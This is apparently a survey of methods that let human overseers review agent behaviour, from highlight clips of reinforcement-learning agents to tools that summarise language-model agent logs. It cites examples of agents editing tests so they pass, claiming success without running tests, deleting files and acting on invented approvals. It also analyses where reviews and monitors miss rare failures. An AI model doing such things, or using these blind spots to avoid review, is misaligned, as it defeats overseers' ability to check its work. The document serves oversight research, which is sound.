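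The advantage did not hold in every setting. Septon and colleagues asked people to identify an agent's top priorities, such as speed or staying in the right-hand lane. HIGHLIGHTS clips beat random ones among the 159 participants who saw Pac-Man, but not among the 127 who saw the highway simulator. The researchers suggest that cars on a simulated highway have few different ways to behave. In both settings, people did better with a chart that split the agent's Q-values by type of reward. When people need to understand an agent's priorities, showing them its Q-values directly may help more than using those values to select clips.

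### Can people tell when to take control?

Huang and colleagues studied a different decision, that of a supervisor who can take over from an agent at any time. Ideally, the supervisor would do so only when the agent is about to make a serious mistake. In their first study, 72 people learned about an agent that plays Pong, a simple video game in which a paddle must hit a ball. One group heard only that the agent wins 95 percent of the time. The other five groups saw sets of critical states that the researchers had put together by hand, with at most one kind of error in each set.

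When a set showed the agent making a wrong move in a critical state, participants trusted the agent significantly less, were less willing to deploy it and thought it needed more help. They also took control significantly more often in one test situation, and the difference was borderline in another. But almost half of the participants who had seen only correct behavior also took control in a situation the agent could handle.

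The second study comes closer to the problem of a hidden failure mode. Huang and colleagues trained two driving policies, one for less than a third as long as the other. The better policy crashed once every 700 time steps on average and the worse one once every 640, so their overall records were similar. But the worse policy failed in a few simple traffic situations that the better one had learned to handle. Sixty participants saw ten critical states from each policy, ten random states, or one minute of continuous driving.

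Of the three groups, only the participants who had seen critical states took control significantly more often from the worse policy than from the better one ($p = 0.001$). Trust ratings leaned in the same direction, but not significantly. This group was also less likely overall to take control, even from the worse policy. That is good if it prevents needless interference, but a supervisor who relaxes after seeing ten well-chosen examples could also miss a real emergency.

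None of these experiments tested whether people could discover an unknown failure. Participants chose the better of two agents, described an agent's goals, or decided whether to take control in situations the researchers had selected. A clip of Pac-Man escaping from three ghosts is good evidence that the agent plays well, but it doesn't reveal an unknown failure. Later researchers used HIGHLIGHTS as a baseline in experiments where people looked for faults, and in others where people read written summaries.

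### Dangers the agent does not recognize

The central weakness of all these methods is that they compute importance from the agent's own value estimates. Suppose a car never encountered a cyclist lying on the road during training. As it approaches one, its Q-values for braking and for holding speed might both be 95. The best Q-value minus the worst is then 0, and so is the best minus the average. If the agent picks randomly between actions with equal Q-values, the entropy is as high as possible. By every definition, this is one of the least important moments of the drive, and the reviewers will see it only if it falls within a clip chosen for another reason.

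Amir and Amir recognize that a poorly trained agent may not know which states a person would consider important. The agents that most need review may therefore produce the least useful summaries. They propose combining the importance values of several agents. This would help if another agent had learned about fallen cyclists, but agents trained in the same simulator are likely to have the same gaps.

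The agent's own values can still reveal some serious failures. Suppose a car has learned that driving on the sidewalk is faster. It might give the sidewalk a value of 95 and waiting in traffic a value of 60. That difference makes the state important, and anyone who watches the clip will see what is wrong. These methods can therefore reveal bad behavior that training has rewarded, but they tend to miss dangers that the agent has never learned to distinguish from safe situations.

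On the problem of unrecognized dangers, Huang and colleagues argue that a person who looks at the critical states can notice what is missing. If none of the states shows a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, the person might infer that the agent doesn't know such moments are dangerous, and take control when one occurs.

Their Pong study tested this by showing one group a set of critical states that left out the situation in which the paddle must move up at once to reach the ball. This group did not rate their trust significantly lower than people who saw a complete and correct set. They tended to take control somewhat more often, but this difference was not significant either ($p = 0.11$). Each group had only about 12 people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

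Still, the conditions favored the reply, because Pong is simple, it had few critical states to remember, and the researchers had asked participants about the relevant situations before showing them the agent's critical states. A reviewer of a driving agent has a much harder job. If the ten examples include no red light, the agent may not treat red lights as critical, or a different example may have represented that cluster, or no red light may have come up in the 10,000 time steps. The reviewer also has to think of a situation to notice that it is missing, which is the difficulty with hidden failure modes. Huang and colleagues call the mental burden on the user the main drawback of their approach.

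Another approach defines importance by actual losses. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the criticality of a moment as the average reward the agent would lose if it took a certain number of random actions in a row. The *safety margin* is the number of random actions the agent can take before its loss is likely to exceed some limit. In the video game Beamrider, the 5 percent of moments with the smallest safety margins contained 47 percent of the agent's losses. A reviewer who looked only at those moments would find losses more than nine times as often as one who looked at random moments. This is better evidence for finding failures than the studies of Pac-Man clips, but it covers only failures that the game already counts, so a harmful action that doesn't reduce the reward would not show up as a loss.

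### Rerunning a language-model agent from one step

A coding agent has no Q-values, but entropy can be computed from the probabilities its language model gives to each possible next piece of text. Low entropy, however, is a poor indicator of what is at stake. The model can be almost certain of the next word simply because the grammar requires it, and it can word the same harmless command in many ways. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) instead gives each step a score called *progress advantage* and treats the step with the lowest score as the one where a failed run went wrong.

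The most direct substitute is to restore the situation before a step, change the action and see what happens. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) built a simulated back office for an online retailer, where language-model agents issue refunds, cancel orders and correct inventory. They collected 62 failed runs, averaging 66 steps. For each run, another language model read the whole log and named one step and a replacement action. The program then restored the exact state before that step, carried out the new action and let the original agent continue on its own.

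An agent might also succeed on a second try by luck, so Canale and Soulis ran a control in which the agent repeated its original action $a_t$ and then continued. Their measure, *causal repair*, is the difference in success rates between the replacement action $a'$ and the original one:

$$\hat\rho(t, a') = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} Y_j(t, a') - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} Y_j(t, a_t),$$

where $Y_j$ is 1 if continuation $j$ succeeds and 0 if it fails, and $m$ is 5. If the agent succeeds in four of five continuations with the new action and in none with the old one, the causal repair is 80 points.

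The best of the 13 models, Grok 4.7, averaged 51.3 points, although no difference between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. There were 5 failures out of 62 that no model could repair. When the researchers made a strong model intervene at the last step, its score fell by 17.1 points, so the choice of step matters. The results show that a single action often makes a large difference to the outcome of a long run, and the measurement does not use the agent's own opinion of that action.

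In principle, a program could try alternatives at every step and show reviewers the steps where the success rate differs most. For a run of 66 steps, the average length here, trying one alternative per step with five continuations each, plus the controls, would require 660 partial runs. The results would also be noisy, because if the agent succeeds about half the time, the standard error of the difference at a single step is about 32 percentage points. Canale and Soulis avoid most of this computation by having a language model choose the step, and they reduce the noise by averaging over many runs.

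Rerunning also requires a copy of the environment that the program can restore exactly. Canale and Soulis check that every recorded action produces the same output as before, which is feasible in a simulated office but not on a live police website. Repeating the false tip from Philadelphia as a control would also have made matters worse.

Reruns avoid the blind spot in the agent's self-assessment, but they depend on the definition of success. Suppose the coding agent passes 95 percent of the time if it edits the tests and 30 percent of the time if it makes an honest repair. The edit is a critical step, and a reviewer who reads it will see the problem. But if the agent deletes a customer's file and the checker looks only at the tests, the deletion doesn't change the measured outcome, so a program that ranks steps by reruns would put it at the bottom of the list.

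### Finding where a failed run went wrong

A method that takes less compute is to have a language model read the log of a failed run and name the *decisive step*, without rerunning anything. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) defines this as the earliest step that introduces the error responsible for the failure. If the agent misreads a refund policy at step 12 and sends the wrong amount at step 40, step 12 is the decisive step.

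The accuracy of this method depends heavily on the benchmark. One difficult benchmark is Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs with human labels. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) found that all the models it prompted directly were poor at locating the failing step, and that larger models were not consistently better. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) used a small model with 7 billion parameters, and many of its guesses on the longer runs were more than 30 steps off.

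Results look much better on Who&When Pro, which has 12,326 failed runs. In *DeFA* (2026), a simple baseline that goes through the log step by step identified the exact step in 66 to 72 percent of the text-based runs, depending on the model, and came within three steps in about 87 percent. The DeFA method, which traces how each step depends on earlier ones, was even more accurate. If a reviewer could rely on a guess to be within three steps, they would need to read only seven steps of a 66-step run, about a tenth of the log.

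But the labels in Who&When Pro come from artificial errors. As *ReCast* (2026) explains, the benchmark's creators took successful runs, inserted an error at one step and kept the runs that then failed. This shows which step caused the failure, but the inserted errors can leave traces that reveal them.

In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) found many such traces. They trained a simple classifier that counts the words in each step without comparing steps, so it can't detect contradictions, such as the agent claiming to have a book that was reported missing in an earlier step. Yet in one part of Who&When Pro, where agents play a text-based game, it found the decisive step in all 311 runs. Xu and Gao also tested the classifier on AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes inserted errors with natural ones and requires an alarm at the first faulty turn. The table shows how often the classifier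 and GPT-4.1, a language model from 2025, identified the exact step.

| Failures | GPT-4.1 | Word-counting classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Text-based game, inserted errors (311 runs) | 58.8% | 100% |
| AFTraj, inserted errors (108 runs) | 48.1% | 65.7% |
| AFTraj, natural errors (55 runs) | 54.5% | 20.0% |

The classifier did well on inserted errors but badly on natural ones, the kind overseers face. In AFTraj, GPT-4.1 was about equally accurate on both kinds. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a newer model, also located 54.5 percent of the natural errors. These figures are rough because there were only 55 natural failures, but they suggest that a reviewer who reads only the suggested step would miss the decisive error almost half the time.

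Training a model on such a benchmark can make the problem worse. In the text-based game, the agent's written reasoning nearly always stops right after the inserted error. Models trained on these runs scored almost 100 percent, but the models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps. Models that had not been trained on the runs lost at most 9 points.

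Some failures have no decisive step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examined failed runs from a customer-service benchmark and looked for the earliest change to the database that made the correct result impossible. Most of the failures had no such change because the agent had left something out, such as a refund it never issued. A reviewer can spot an omission only by knowing what should have happened, and a clip of any single moment may look fine.

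Even a perfect method for locating decisive steps would need runs already known to have failed. It would help reviewers get through those runs faster and see why each one failed. But a run in which the agent tampers with the tests counts as a success, so nobody would look for the step that went wrong.

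## Summaries meant to let a reviewer predict the agent

A reviewer who has watched a few clips of critical states still has to guess what the agent does in other states. *Machine teaching* chooses examples to make those guesses more accurate. A program simulates a reviewer using an assumed model of how people generalize from examples, then searches for the few examples that would let this simulated reviewer predict the agent best.

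Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, write the objective as

$$\max_{T \subseteq \mathcal{D}} \; \rho\big(\hat\pi(T, M),\, \pi^*\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |T| = k.$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ contains pairs of a state and the action the agent takes in it, $T$ is a summary of $k$ such pairs, and $M$ is the assumed model of the reader. This reader would reconstruct the policy $\hat\pi(T, M)$ from the summary, while the agent's real policy is $\pi^*$. The function $\rho$ measures how similar the two policies are, for example by the share of unseen states in which they choose the same action. A program can compute all of this before anyone sees the summary, but the result is useful only if $M$ resembles the people who will read the summary.

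### Inferring goals or copying actions

A reader of the summary might infer the agent's rewards from its behavior and then plan as the agent would. Inferring rewards this way is called *inverse reinforcement learning*, because ordinary reinforcement learning derives behavior from rewards. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) illustrates it with a delivery robot on a grid. The robot loses 1 point for each move and 3 for each muddy tile, but the reader doesn't know the penalty for mud. In the first example, the robot makes two extra moves to avoid a muddy tile, so the penalty must be at least 2. In the second, avoiding the mud would take four extra moves and the robot drives straight through, so the penalty is at most 4. From these two examples, the reader can predict that the robot will drive through one muddy tile if the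 detour takes six extra moves, and that it will make a two-move detour to avoid two muddy tiles in a row.

Another reader uses *imitation learning*, expecting the agent to do what it did in a similar state. If the robot turned left at mud in the first example, this reader predicts a left turn at the next muddy tile, even if the detour there is six moves long. To teach this reader, the summary needs an example of each kind of state, such as mud ahead with a short way around and mud ahead with a long one.

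Lage and colleagues built one selection procedure for readers who infer the agent's goals and another for readers who copy its behavior. For the first, they adapted an algorithm that looks for the smallest set of trajectories that rules out every reward function inconsistent with the agent's policy. For the second, their program links states by similarity, uses known actions to predict actions in similar states, and repeatedly adds the example that leaves the fewest wrong predictions.

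### When the assumption about the reader is wrong

Lage and colleagues tested both procedures in three simulated settings. Two were games: a 9-by-9 gridworld with tiles of five colors, each worth a different reward, and a small Pac-Man game with one food pellet and one ghost. In the third, an agent treating HIV used six biomarkers to decide whether to give each of two drugs. Both simulated readers then tried to reconstruct the policy from both kinds of summary. With few exceptions, each did best with the summary made for it. The table gives the simulated readers' accuracy on unseen states for the summaries that were later shown to people.

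| Setting | Summary made for a reader who | Accuracy if the reader copies | Accuracy if the reader infers goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | copies | 89% | 44% |
| HIV | infers goals | 76% | 91% |
| Gridworld | copies | 63% | 20% |
| Gridworld | infers goals | 24% | 91% |

Random guessing in the gridworld is right 20 percent of the time, so a reader who infers goals learns nothing useful there from a summary made for a reader who copies. *Toward Robust Policy Summarization* (2019), a companion abstract by the same researchers, reports that some summaries for Pac-Man and HIV still worked fairly well for the kind of reader they weren't made for, but none did for the gridworld. Someone who doesn't know how reviewers will reason could look for a summary that works tolerably for both kinds of reader.

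People learned less from the summaries than the simulated users did. In the human study, 147 participants each saw one summary, for either the HIV agent or the gridworld agent, and predicted nine of its actions in new states. For the HIV agent, where chance was 25 percent, they were right 45 percent of the time with the summary made for copying and 33 percent with the one made for inferring goals, a significant difference ($p < 0.001$). When they explained their predictions, 78 percent described copying, for instance by looking for the most similar blood test, and only one person described inferring a goal.

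In the gridworld, matching the summary to the way participants made predictions made no difference. Accuracy was 38 percent with the summary designed for copying and 37 percent with the one designed for inferring goals. About 15 percent of participants described copying, 27 percent described inferring goals, and the rest gave descriptions too vague to classify. Those who inferred goals predicted 66 percent of the actions correctly, compared with 27 percent for those who copied, but they did no better with the summary designed for them.

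The HIV result is also less clear-cut than it looks, because the summary for copying showed 12 separate states, while the other showed four sequences of three states each. People may have done better with the first because its examples were more varied. In the gridworld, some participants made a mistake that neither model would have predicted. They thought the agent was heading for the center of the screen, although they had been told that only tile color mattered.

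More people inferred goals in a later study. In the thesis *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) asked participants to explain their predictions while they learned about two simple grid robots. Of the 25 who gave explanations, 15 mostly reasoned about rewards and costs and only 2 mostly copied. Those who reasoned about rewards generally predicted best. But the study found no significant support for its main hypotheses, that explaining one's answers and correcting wrong examples would help.

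### Adjusting the examples to real people

People don't reason as precisely as the simulated readers. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) taught people the driving style of a simulated car. For a perfect reasoner, their program chose a single example trajectory, because it was optimal for only one of the candidate goals. People learned little from it, but did significantly better with examples chosen for a reader who can't tell similar-looking trajectories apart.

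In the same study, people who saw the car merge in front of another vehicle but never saw it slow down and merge behind tended to conclude that it always merged in front. They predicted the other cases worse than people who had seen no merging at all. The researchers therefore added a bonus to the objective for including at least one example of each driving strategy. Only examples chosen with both this bonus and the imprecise reader model did significantly better than examples from random environments ($p = 0.049$).

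Another option is to check what the reader has understood. Lee and colleagues had their program quiz participants, update its estimate of their beliefs after each answer, and choose further examples to correct their mistakes. They measured *regret*, the difference in reward between the robot's real path and the path a participant predicted. Regret was 43 percent lower than in a group that saw a fixed series of examples, even though the median number of examples and quizzes combined was the same. Each group had 68 people, and most of the benefit came from the harder of two tasks. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had modeled beliefs without quizzing people, which improved predictions on difficult tests but worsened them on easy ones.

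### Why a good summary can leave out a rare failure

Even a perfect model of the reader doesn't make these summaries good at revealing hidden failures. Suppose a coding agent's log contains 10,000 states, and in 20 of them the agent edits the tests instead of the program. From a summary of 24 examples, the assumed reader correctly predicts 9,000 actions, or 90 percent, but none of the 20 edits. The least useful example in the summary teaches the reader about 60 ordinary states. If the program replaces it with one of the edits, and the reader then predicts all 20 edits correctly, the score becomes

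$$\frac{9{,}000 - 60 + 20}{10{,}000} = 89.6\%.$$

The score has gone down, so the program keeps the ordinary example. A reader who predicts everything except the edits scores 99.8 percent, which looks nearly perfect.

The overseers could give each state a weight $w(s)$ and maximize

$$\rho_w = \frac{\sum_s w(s)\,\mathbf{1}[\hat\pi(s) = \pi^*(s)]}{\sum_s w(s)},$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 otherwise. If each edit counts 100 times as much as an ordinary state, the replacement gains 2,000 points and loses 60, so the program makes it. But to assign that weight, somebody must already know that these states are failures. The bonus for covering every driving strategy has the same limitation. It would bring in a rare failure that had its own category, but the researchers had defined the categories in advance.

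Assuming that readers infer goals also creates a problem when the agent's behavior involves features they weren't told about. Lee and colleagues told participants which features of the world affected the robot's reward and left them to work out how much. Suppose the list includes only moves and mud, but the robot also drives over flower beds. No combination of penalties for moves and mud explains this behavior, so the reader has no way to represent it.

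Summaries of teams of agents can also leave out rare failures. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) draw a diagram of which robots completed which tasks and in what order. They call a diagram *correct* if every path through it agrees with the order in which each robot worked, and *complete* if each robot's full sequence of tasks appears on some path. They prove that their algorithm's diagram of a single run is always both. For many runs, they suggest showing a representative diagram, such as the most frequent one. If robots on a rescue mission skip a victim in 5 runs out of 1,000, that diagram can be correct and complete for the run it depicts and still not show the failure.

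### Putting the policy into words

A few sentences can describe more runs than a few clips can show, and the reader doesn't have to work out the pattern alone. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) have a language model write the summary. They first run the agent for 50 episodes. A rule-based program turns each observation and action into text, such as a description of nearby objects followed by "turn left". GPT-4 Turbo then receives the whole log, a description of the task and a request to summarize the agent's policy.

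The model writes ten summaries. A second model converts each into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the program averages the ten lists. It then chooses the summary whose list is fifth closest to this average, because the closest summaries tend to be too general and the farthest go into too much detail about particular situations.

Six graduate students with reinforcement learning experience checked the model's summaries of six agents in simple grid games. They watched about two minutes of video of each agent and wrote their own descriptions. The summaries captured 81 percent of the experts' points, with half credit for partial matches. The experts then scored the model's points the same way, and the summaries received 82 percent. In one case, the model invented the claim that an agent "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles", and none of the experts accepted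 it. An expert who watches only two minutes of video may reject a true claim or overlook a rare failure, so these figures measure agreement about typical behavior.

One of the agents failed to unlock a door in about 7 percent of 500 test episodes. At that rate, a log of 50 episodes has a 97 percent chance of containing at least one failure. But the three insights that Admoni and colleagues list from the agent's summary describe how well it finds keys, how directly it moves and how quickly it finishes, with "near-maximal" rewards, so a supervisor who read only those insights would not learn that it ever fails.

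The user study compared the text summaries with videos from HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which picks varied important moments. The 192 participants who remained after exclusions watched two minutes of an agent's behavior, then saw both kinds of summary and rated them. The text received higher ratings on every question, and 75.5 percent of participants considered it better for understanding the agent. Several wrote that the text explained the behavior, while the video left them to interpret it themselves.

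Then each participant received only one kind of summary and had to match it to one of three short videos of different agents. Accuracy did not differ significantly between text and video for any of the three agents summarized, but for one of them, people who had read the text were significantly more confident in their answers. The explanations they liked may therefore have been no more informative than the clips, and a reviewer shouldn't treat a satisfying explanation as evidence that the summary is right.

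### Testing hypotheses on a whole log

A language model can't read a large log of coding runs all at once because the text doesn't fit into its input. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026), from Scale AI, divides the work among several copies of a model. An Orchestrator coordinates the other copies and writes the final report. Scouts look at samples of typically 50 to 200 trajectories and propose hypotheses about the agent's behavior. Each Investigator tests one hypothesis on the full log or a large part of it.

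Suppose a Scout notices two runs in which the agent reports success without running the tests. An Investigator then has a cheaper model read the other trajectories and record whether the agent ran the tests and whether it reported success in each. The Investigator adds these answers to a table as new columns, and can then count how often the agent reported success without running the tests and compare successful runs with failed ones. It labels the hypothesis confirmed, refuted or inconclusive. The report includes only confirmed findings, each with its frequency, quotations and the numbers of the source trajectories.

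The Scouts also look for things the agent failed to do. A text search can't find a missing test run directly, so a Scout's instructions are to imagine what the log would contain if the agent had run the tests, search for that, and compare the runs with and without it. This helps with the omissions that have no single decisive step.

In 250 attempts at expert-level questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, the agent gave 112 wrong answers after using Python. In 94 of these, the code ran without errors but implemented the wrong mathematical model, so no error message would have drawn a reviewer's attention. The agent checked its work in 19 runs but never noticed the mistake, because it checked the arithmetic and not the model.

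Manglik and colleagues tested whether such reports help engineers fix an agent. Twelve professionals each had 90 minutes to improve the harness of an agent that edits spreadsheets. Six used a report from Insights Generator, and six used one from a simpler system with the same division of roles but no shared table of results. The original agent solved 27.0 percent of the test tasks. The engineers' versions averaged 57.4 percent with the Insights Generator report and 43.2 percent with the other ($p = 0.016$). But all six engineers in a group read the same report, so the result could reflect one unusually good or bad report. On APEX-Agents, a harder set of tasks from law, banking and consulting, the versions made by 16 engineers scored 20.5 percent with a report from Insights Generator and 18.4 percent with one from the simpler system, compared with 19.4 percent for the original agent ($p =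 0.053$).

When 12 experts rated individual findings from the two spreadsheet reports, the average ratings were almost the same, at 4.25 and 4.22 out of 5. Agreement among the experts was also poor.

In another experiment, a coding agent repeatedly revised the harness without human help. On the spreadsheet tasks, it reached 88 percent in one trial with Insights Generator reports and 83 percent with only the raw trajectories. On APEX-Agents, the researchers used a separate set of tasks to choose among the revised versions. The chosen version solved 28 of 144 test tasks when the agent had revised it using the reports and 39 when it had used the raw trajectories, while the original solved about 31. The best version from any stage of revision with the reports solved 42, but developers can't use test scores to choose a version. A single trial can't establish whether reports or raw trajectories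 work better, but a good summary is not always better than the raw trajectories.

The first stage is the weak point for finding rare failures. In the earlier example, 5 of 10,000 runs contain a file deletion that nobody knows about. A Scout that reads 200 random runs has a 90 percent chance of seeing none of the five, and eight Scouts with non-overlapping samples have a 42 percent chance of missing them all. If all the Scouts miss the deletions, the Investigators will too, because they test only what a Scout has proposed. A Scout can search the whole log for deleted files, but it may not run that search. The logs in these experiments contained fewer than 300 trajectories, and none of the experiments measured how often the system finds a rare planted failure.

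A report on the 236 trajectories from APEX-Agents cost about $174 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $19 with GLM-5.3 Flash, a model with downloadable weights. With Claude spending capped at $10 or $25, the system used up its budget before it started any Investigators, so the reports contained untested hypotheses.

### What summarizers leave out and make up

A written summary can omit something that happened or include something that didn't, the two errors that Boggess and colleagues rule out for their diagrams. Omissions are harder to measure because someone has to know what the summary should have contained. Manglik and colleagues pooled the findings of all the systems they tested on the spreadsheet log and grouped them into 50 distinct observations. Insights Generator contributed to only 12 of them. Some of the other 38 may be trivial or wrong, but a team that relied on one report would have missed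 many leads.

To look for invented claims, researchers had a language model read up to three of the trajectories cited for each finding. It judged about 82 percent of the findings from all systems to be fully supported and the rest to be partly supported or unsupported. In four Insights Generator reports on APEX-Agents, 7 of 35 findings were unsupported. When the researchers removed these seven, automated judges rated the reports lower and, in direct comparisons, chose the unfiltered version in 13 of 16 rounds. Tuning a summarizer to score well with such judges may therefore increase unsupported claims.

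Invented claims can also enter the log before any reviewer sees it. When a run becomes too long for a model's input, many agents summarize their work so far, discard most of the history and continue from the summary. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) compared such summaries with a record of what the agent was allowed to do. Two small open models invented restrictions in 1.2 and 2.4 percent of summaries, and permissions in 0.1 and 1.3 percent. These rates are probably underestimates, because Chu checked only summaries that a rule-based program had flagged.

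In one case, a person approved renaming something and then withdrew the approval, but the agent's summary recorded a conditional approval. When Chu restarted the agent from this summary four times, it did the renaming twice. After Chu replaced the false sentence with neutral text, it never did. Across 120 such runs, replacing false approvals reduced unauthorized actions from 24 to 7. The reduction was smaller in a later set of 48 runs, from 17 to 11. A reviewer who reads only the last summary would believe that the agent had permission.

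The vague instruction "Some actions need approval" caused part of the problem. When Chu replaced it with a sentence explaining where approval requirements come from, the share of summaries containing invented restrictions fell from 1.8 to 0.3 percent on new kinds of tasks.

The failures that overseers look for can occur at rates far below these percentages. Suppose a model summarizes each of the 10,000 coding runs and wrongly reports a deleted file in 0.5 percent of them. Even if it also reports all five real deletions, only about one in eleven of its deletion reports will be true, because about 50 will be false.

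### Linking each claim to the log

If every reported deletion comes with its run number, step number and exact command, a reviewer can check all 55 in an afternoon. Without these details, the reviewer would have to search 55 whole trajectories, and might reasonably give up after the first ten reports turned out to be false. Admoni and colleagues propose something similar for video, pairing each pattern in the text with clips that show it.

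A program can do some of the checking, such as confirming that a cited trajectory exists, that a quotation matches it word for word and that a count agrees with the recorded data. In the Insights Generator reports on the spreadsheet tasks and Humanity's Last Exam, all 951 cited trajectories existed, and every count the researchers could recompute was right. But only 62 percent of the quotations in the spreadsheet reports and 41 percent in the Humanity's Last Exam reports matched word for word. The rest may be harmless paraphrases, but a paraphrase can change who approved what. A summarizer could avoid this problem by giving only step numbers and letting a program copy the text.

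An exact quotation can still fail to support the claim. In the finding about faulty Python code, a program can verify that there were 112 wrong answers with Python, but somebody has to read the code to decide whether 94 of them used the wrong mathematical model. The source of the quotation also matters. A coding agent can write "all tests pass" without running them, so the output of the test command is much better evidence than the agent's statement.

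Links can't support a claim that something never happened, such as "the agent never edits the tests". To support that kind of claim, the summarizer has to describe how it searched and how many runs it covered. Links also don't show what the summarizer left out. A reviewer can look for omissions by reading a random sample of the trajectories that the report doesn't cite.

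## Showing where agents or versions behave differently

A reviewer who sees only one agent has to judge whether an action is strange without comparing it to anything. Overseers can often compare the agent with its previous version or with other models that attempted the same tasks. The reviewer can then usually skip behavior the agents share and focus on explaining specific differences.

### Two agents in the same situation

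Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, point out a weakness of choosing clips for each agent separately, as HIGHLIGHTS does. Two competent drivers will probably rate the same moments as important and act correctly in them, so their summaries look alike even if they drive differently the rest of the time. Amitai and Amir's proposed program, DISAGREEMENTS, chooses clips for both agents jointly.

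The program runs one agent, the *Leader*, in a simulator and checks at every step what the other agent, the *Disagreer*, would do. If they choose different actions, $\pi_L(s) \neq \pi_D(s)$, the state $s$ is a disagreement. The Disagreer then takes over for $h$ steps while the program records the states it reaches. The program then restores the simulator to $s$ and continues with the Leader. After ten games the agents swap roles, because the Leader determines which states come up.

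Most disagreements have no consequences. One car overtakes a truck on the left, the other on the right, and ten steps later both are in front of it. The program therefore ranks each disagreement by how far apart the two continuations end:

$$\mathrm{Im}(s) = \left|V(s^{L}_{+h}) - V(s^{D}_{+h})\right|, \qquad V(s) = V^L(s) + V^D(s).$$

Here $s^{L}_{+h}$ is the state the Leader reaches $h$ steps after the disagreement, and $V^L(s)$ is the Leader's highest Q-value in state $s$, after its Q-values across all states are rescaled to range from 0 to 1. Suppose the Leader brakes behind the truck and reaches a state that the two agents value at 0.9 and 0.8. The Disagreer holds its speed and crashes, reaching a state they value at 0.1 and 0.2. The importance is $|1.7 - 0.3| = 1.4$, out of a possible 2. Viewers see the five most important disagreements, with both agents on the screen at once. The program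 leaves out clips that overlap too much or begin or end in the same state.

Comparing two agents can reveal some important situations that a single agent's importance scores miss. Suppose only one of two cars has learned to brake for a fallen cyclist. The program records their disagreement and ranks it by what happens several steps later, when even the car that didn't brake may give the crash a low value. If neither car has learned to brake and both hold their speed, the program records nothing.

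Adding up the two agents' values can also hide a disagreement between them. Suppose one car has learned to value being on the sidewalk at 0.9 and waiting in traffic at 0.4, while a more cautious car values them at 0.2 and 0.7. The values for each outcome add up to 1.1, so the importance is 0, and reviewers will not see that one of the cars drives on the sidewalk. The formula gives its highest scores when the agents agree on which outcome is worse, so it is more useful for finding the more skillful agent than for finding one that has learned the wrong goal.

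Amitai and Amir tested the program on 74 people with three agents that play Frogger, a video game in which a frog must cross a road and a river. The agents averaged 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000 points. Participants who saw separate HIGHLIGHTS clips struggled to pick the better agent. Their explanations suggest that the best agent looked indecisive to them, probably because one of its clips showed the frog hopping between logs. Participants who saw disagreements picked the better agent significantly more often for all three pairs ($p < 0.001$ for the two pairs that included the best agent, and $p = 0.018$ for the third).

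A second study, with 45 people, was less conclusive. The driving agents were rewarded for different behavior, such as keeping their distance or driving fast in the right-hand lane, and participants judged which agent in a pair showed a given trait more strongly. For one pair, participants did better when shown disagreements than when shown HIGHLIGHTS clips ($p = 0.014$), but mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of one agent happened to show that agent only in the right-hand lane. For the other pair, they did somewhat worse with disagreements on one question, but the difference was not significant.

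Both studies varied how clips were selected as well as how they were shown. The disagreement clips showed the two agents together, starting from the same situation, while the HIGHLIGHTS clips showed them in separate videos. No participants saw randomly chosen disagreements, so the improvement in the Frogger study may come largely from the side-by-side view rather than from how the disagreements were ranked.

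### Comparing the logs of language-model agents

Two coding agents fixing the same bug soon run different commands and edit different files, so they are rarely in the same state again. They also have no Q-values. But a program can still compare how often each agent takes each kind of action. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) presents a tool that does this using only logs.

Hodoscope splits every trajectory into single actions, each with the response it received. A language model summarizes each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for the likely reason. It leaves out the names of files and libraries so that reading part of a file gets nearly the same summary in any project. An embedding model converts each summary into a long list of numbers, giving similar lists to summaries with similar meanings. Then t-SNE reduces each list to two numbers, which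 place the action as a point $x_i$ on a flat map, close to similar actions.

Next, Hodoscope estimates how densely each group of trajectories occupies each part of the map. A group might be all the runs of one model. The program places a small smooth mound over each of the group's $n_g$ points and averages the mounds:

$$\hat f_g(x) = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} k_h(x - x_i),$$

where $k_h$ is a mound of width $h$. For each action in group $g$, the *density gap* is the density of its own group at that point minus the average density of the other groups:

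$$\Delta_i = \hat f_g(x_i) - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{g' \neq g} \hat f_{g'}(x_i),$$

where $G$ is the number of groups. Suppose a new version of the coding agent has a density of 0.30 in the region where agents edit tests, and three older versions have 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. The gap there is 0.28. Where agents open files, all four versions may have a density of about 0.90, so the gap is close to 0 even though this is the most common action.

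If reviewers simply read the actions with the largest gaps, they would see one test edit after another. Hodoscope therefore converts the gaps into weights $w_i$ between 0 and 1, starts with the action of greatest weight, and then repeatedly chooses

$$i^* = \arg\max_i \; w_i \, d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the distance on the map from action $i$ to the nearest action already chosen. A second test edit with a weight of 1 at a distance of 0.05 scores 0.05. An unusual deletion with a weight of 0.6 at a distance of 2 scores 1.2, so it comes next.

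Summarizing is the most expensive step, costing about $35 for 11,855 actions, or 0.3 cents per action. At that price, summarizing the 345,667 public trajectories that Zhao and colleagues collected would cost about $35,000, assuming 34 actions per trajectory. Cheaper models from 2024 summarized almost as well.

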